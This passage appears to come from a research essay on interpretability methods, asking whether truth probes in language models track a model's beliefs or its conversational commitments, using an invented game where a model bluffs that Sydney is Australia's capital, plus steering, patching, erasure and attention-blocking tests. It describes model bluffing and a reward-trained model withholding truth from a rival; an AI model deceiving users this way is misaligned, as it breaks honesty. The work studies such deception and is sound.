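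In the mixed result, the baseline is 0.12. The contrast is 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23 for the model's commitments, 0 for the user's commitments, and 0.38 − 0.12 = 0.26 for common ground. This again rules out the user's commitments as an explanation of the scores. The model's commitments alone can't explain the high score for the supposition, and common ground alone can't explain the high score for the disputed bluff.

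The probe might still combine the model's commitments with common ground, or it might follow the answer expected in the conversation, which is "Sydney" in exactly the three dialogues with high scores. The log odds favor the second explanation, because they rise in the same three dialogues. The game seems to have affected the answers on the form.

The researchers can estimate how much of the effect is associated with likelihood by comparing different claims within the same dialogue. Suppose the probe's score rises by 0.10 for each extra point of log odds. The disputed bluff's log odds are 1.6 points above the baseline's −4.0, so its adjusted score is 0.35 − 0.16 = 0.19. The supposition's are 1.8 points above, so its adjusted score is 0.38 − 0.18 = 0.20. The adjustment reduces the contrast for the model's commitments from 0.23 to 0.07 and the contrast for common ground from 0.26 to 0.08, a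 drop of about 70% in each.

This adjustment can remove too much. If the model's commitment makes "true" more likely on the form, subtracting likelihood also subtracts part of the commitment's effect on the score. A different dialogue would give better evidence. After the user accepts the bluff, the model gets a system message, hidden from the user, saying that the game is over and that it should answer honestly from now on. The model hasn't taken anything back, so it is still committed to Sydney, but the expected answer is now "Canberra". The commitment is the better explanation if the score stays high, and the expected answer is if the score falls to the baseline.

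Real results would also need margins of error. Each claim supplies scores for all six dialogues, so the researchers should estimate the margins by resampling whole claims. They should also decide in advance how large a contrast has to be to matter, because with enough claims even a contrast of 0.02 could be clearly different from zero but give little evidence about what the probe reads.

### Could the game create a temporary belief?

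The high scores after the bluffs could reflect a short-lived belief rather than a record of what the model has said. To bluff well, the model might come to represent the false claim as true until the game ends. The role-play view makes this plausible, since the bluffer is a character who acts as though Sydney were the capital.

All six dialogues open with the same prompt, so if the prompt alone changed the model's belief, the score should also be high after the quotation and the user's rejected claim. This is only a partial test, because the model might adopt the belief only for the claims it bluffs about. Researchers can test for that by naming the claim in the prompt ("If the user asks about Australia's capital, say that it is Sydney") and taking readouts at three points.

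| Reading | Before anyone mentions the capital | After the user accepts the bluff | After a hidden message ends the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's commitments | low | high | high |
| Temporary belief | high | high | low |
| Expected answer, in conversation | high | high | low |

The first column matters most. The model hasn't vouched for anything before the subject comes up, so a high score there can't reflect a commitment. The last column is less decisive, because a belief might outlast the game that produced it. The model could also form the belief only when it speaks, and then the belief reading would predict a low score in the first column too.

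The temporary-belief and expected-answer readings predict the same scores, so the scores alone won't separate them. Questions that depend on the claim without mentioning it can help. While the game is still on, the form might include a question about where to send a passport application to the federal government. A model that briefly believed the bluff should send it to Sydney, while one that was only ready to say "Sydney" should send it to Canberra, because nothing in the game calls for a wrong address.

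If the score was high before the bluff and the application also went to Sydney, the game would have produced something that works like a belief while the game lasts. It would not be the model's own belief as defined at the start, which has to guide the model across settings, not just in one game. If the application went to Canberra and the score rose only once the model had made its claim, it would be hard to argue that the model held a temporary belief. However, only an intervention on the activations could show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

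## How could one show that the model uses a direction as a belief or as a record?

A probe can read a property perfectly even if the model never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

For an input of 5, h = (5, 0, 5) and y = 5. A probe could read the input from h₁ without error, but changing h₁ would not change y, because h₁ has a weight of 0 in the output and the network uses h₃ instead.

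Truth directions in language models can go unused in much the same way. In the secret-bit game from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe recovered the bit perfectly, yet small pushes along its direction, up to 8.6% of a typical activation's length, never made a reward-trained model tell a rival the truth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe's direction into smaller features. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, removing them changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe. A probe's weights alone therefore don't show what the model uses.

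### Four interventions

Researchers test how the model uses a direction by changing its activations or attention while keeping the text fixed. Suppose that at the end of a dialogue, the first entry of the activation h represents how strongly the model believes that Sydney is the capital, and the second how firmly it is committed to that claim. After a bluff, the model disbelieves the claim but is committed to it, so h = (−2, 3).

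In **steering**, the researcher picks a direction d of length 1 and a dose α, replaces the activation h with h + αd, and lets the model continue. With d = (1, 0) and α = 4, the activation (−2, 3) becomes (2, 3), as if the model believed its own bluff. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along truth directions reliably changes behavior. That result alone doesn't show whether a direction works as a belief or as a commitment.

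**Activation patching** copies a value from another text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a dose. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", with the saved activation in place of the component's own.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

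A researcher can also copy only the part of an activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Suppose the model has retracted its bluff in another dialogue, where h_A = (−2, −1). Patching from that dialogue along (0, 1) turns (−2, 3) into (−2, −1), which changes the commitment to match the retraction and leaves the belief unchanged.

**Erasing** a direction v removes the part of h that lies along it, by replacing h with h − (v·h)v. For example, erasing (0, 1) turns (−2, 3) into (−2, 0). One pass is often not enough, because other directions may carry the same information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the direction the classifier found, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. If the model's behavior then changes,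 that behavior probably depended on the information. Patching instead tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

Erasing any direction might damage the model, so researchers also erase the same number of random directions as a control. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), erasing random directions left the model's accuracy at 100%.

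**Blocking attention** stops information from passing directly between two parts of the text. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as attention knockout. It works because attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a token's score to −∞ makes its weight 0. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Geva and colleagues blocked every head in several neighboring layers at once.

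### Opposite predictions

If a model represents beliefs and commitments separately, editing one should leave the other unchanged. In the disputed bluff from the previous section, the model is committed to the answer Sydney but believes the answer is Canberra, so each edit has a different answer to change.

| Test after the bluff | Belief pushed towards Sydney | Commitment to Sydney removed |
|---|---|---|
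| Inference: is the capital on the coast? | changes to yes | stays no |
| Choice: where should a real passport application go? | changes to Sydney | stays Canberra |
| Third party's form: is Sydney the capital? | changes to true | stays false |
| Report: which claims have you made and not withdrawn? | still includes Sydney | no longer includes Sydney |
| Defence: the user asks for reasons | still defends Sydney | stops defending Sydney |
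| Contradiction: the user says, "So we agree it's Canberra" | still objects | no longer objects |

The report covers claims that still stand because a model could copy the word "Sydney" from the transcript without tracking commitments. Defence is a less clear test, since a model might defend its bluff more strongly if it came to believe it.

The question about the coast also helps distinguish a change of belief from an edit that only makes the word "Sydney" more likely. Both would redirect the passport application and leave Sydney in the report, but only the change of belief would change the answer about the coast from "no" to "yes".

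### The Sydney example with both edits

**The rates in this table are invented.** Each is an average over many claims like the one about Sydney.

| Edit | Application sent to Sydney | Report includes Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 96% |
| Random direction, same size | 5% | 95% |
| Belief pushed towards Sydney | 68% | 94% |
| Commitment to Sydney removed | 6% | 31% |

The belief edit changes the application by 64 percentage points and the report by 2, while the commitment edit changes the report by 65 points and the application by 2. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The commitment edit rules out the possibility that the report is harder to change than the application, which could have explained the belief edit's results on their own.

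Researchers could then steer along an ordinary truth probe's direction and see whether this changes the application, the report or both. If both changed, the probe might combine a belief with a record. Schouten and colleagues showed that moving a premise along a truth direction changes the scores of statements that follow from it, but they didn't test choices or reports.

Some results would count against the distinction. If every direction that changed the report also changed the application by a similar amount, the model would probably use a single state for both. If the commitment edit changed only the wording of the report, and the model still defended Sydney and objected to Canberra, the direction would represent what the model says about the conversation rather than a commitment.

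If an edit didn't change the report, the result would be harder to interpret. Steele and colleagues' results suggest that models reread the text when they have to use someone's view. An edit at the end of the dialogue might then have no effect, because the model can recover the claim from the earlier turn. Researchers can test this by stopping the model from reading that turn.

### Blocking attention to the assertion

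If the record of an assertion exists only in the dialogue, the model should lose it when later tokens can't attend to the assertion, but should keep the knowledge in its weights.

*The Culture Within* (2026) describes a similar test with false statements about local customs. Models gave etiquette advice for a named country after the prompt stated a false custom, and the researchers blocked attention from the answer tokens to that statement. The table gives the percentage of answers that did not follow the false custom.

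| Condition | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| False statement, attention intact | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| False statement, attention blocked in all layers | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Blocking the false statement returned resistance almost exactly to its level without the statement. Blocking another, equally long part of the prompt changed resistance by only −4.2 points in Llama and +0.8 points in Gemma. On questions that Llama answered correctly without the false statement, blocking it raised resistance from 25.5% to 88.9%, so the statement had overridden Llama's knowledge without removing it.

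In the disputed bluff, if the model can't attend to its own turn, its report should no longer mention Sydney, but the passport application should still go to Canberra. If the bluff had raised the truth probe's score, the score should return to its baseline. By contrast, if a model has been fine-tuned to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, the probe's score for that claim should stay high even when the model can't attend to a turn that asserts it.

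But a drop in the score wouldn't prove that the probe had been reading a commitment. If a user had persuaded the model that Sydney was the capital, blocking the user's turn would remove the evidence as well as the record. The test distinguishes between what the model takes from the dialogue and what it learned in training, but only the passport question and others like it can distinguish between a belief based on the dialogue and a commitment.

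**Copies in later tokens** complicate the test, because they can preserve a statement's information after its own activations are overwritten. A second experiment in *The Culture Within* left attention intact and overwrote the activations of the false statement from a chosen layer onwards. Overwriting after layer 8 of Llama raised resistance from 18.0% to 61.0%, but overwriting after layer 16 raised it only to 26.2%, because other tokens already held the information.

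*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that one or two layers of attention were enough for surrounding tokens to store information that later copying depended on. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that commas and full stops also store information, in the form of summaries of earlier phrases that can matter as much as the phrases themselves.

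In the Sydney dialogue, the model's representation of the user's reply "I don't accept that" could therefore contain a copy of the claim. If researchers blocked attention to the bluff only from the final answer, that copy would remain, and a score that stayed high could be mistaken for evidence of knowledge stored in the weights. They should instead block attention to the bluff from every later token, in every layer. As a control, they should separately block attention to an equally long turn on another topic, because blocking any turn shifts attention to the remaining tokens.

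### Patches that work through dormant pathways

An edit can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. In the tiny network, h₂ is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Suppose researchers patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₂ with h₁, a value that doesn't affect the output. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, even though h₃, which the network normally uses, hasn't changed. Judging by the output alone, the researchers could mistake v for the direction in which the network stores its input.

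Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". They trained directions to make the model prefer "John" and patched along them in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

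| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer didn't help. In the residual stream, the effect passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend working there, which is also where most truth probes read.

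In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions and regard them as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction for h₃, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

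That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but the misleading direction passes too, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' wider point that the test isn't decisive. They also note that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and conclude that the patch found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

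To tell a belief from a record, it matters more whether the model uses the route in ordinary conversation than whether the route is called an "illusion". A useful control is to patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must partly cancel it. The 140.7% in the residual stream is an example, so even the sound direction's effect is partly inflated. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training that rewards large effects. Truth probes learn from labels instead, so the problem is less likely but still possible.

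### Activations outside their normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that common interventions often create activations the model would never produce on its own. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, an intervention that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways.

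Checking how far an edited activation lies from natural ones isn't enough to show that the edit works through a pathway the model normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that were inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the edits that succeeded through these pathways (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46).

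In their own test of what happens after the edit, Liu and Chen reran the model while holding later units within the range they show when normal text leads to the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units out of range. When only the combination of units was abnormal, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

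The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but there Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the edited directions away from the one the model normally uses.

For the Sydney experiment, researchers should report each dose as a share of the activation's usual length, start with small doses, and repeat successful edits with the later units kept within their usual range. If the passport application then goes back to Canberra, the edit probably didn't work through the model's normal belief.

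### Directions that overlap

Beliefs and commitments usually agree, so probes for them may learn overlapping directions. Suppose the belief direction is b = (1, 0) and the probe for commitment finds c = (0.6, 0.8). Steering by −5 along c moves an activation from (−2, 3) to (−5, −1). This removes the commitment but also pushes the belief further towards false. A change in the model's private choices therefore wouldn't show that belief and commitment are a single state.

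One control is to subtract the shared part:

c − (c·b)b = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Steering along the remainder changes only the second entry. Researchers should also remove the commitment part from the belief direction and steer along what is left, reading both probes after each edit to check that only the intended score moved. Erasing needs extra care because the repeated procedure from *Amnesic Probing* also alters unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that both methods remove the target more selectively.

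Subtracting the overlap can also remove something the model uses. If both edits stop working without the shared part, the model may use one signal for both what it believes and what it has claimed.
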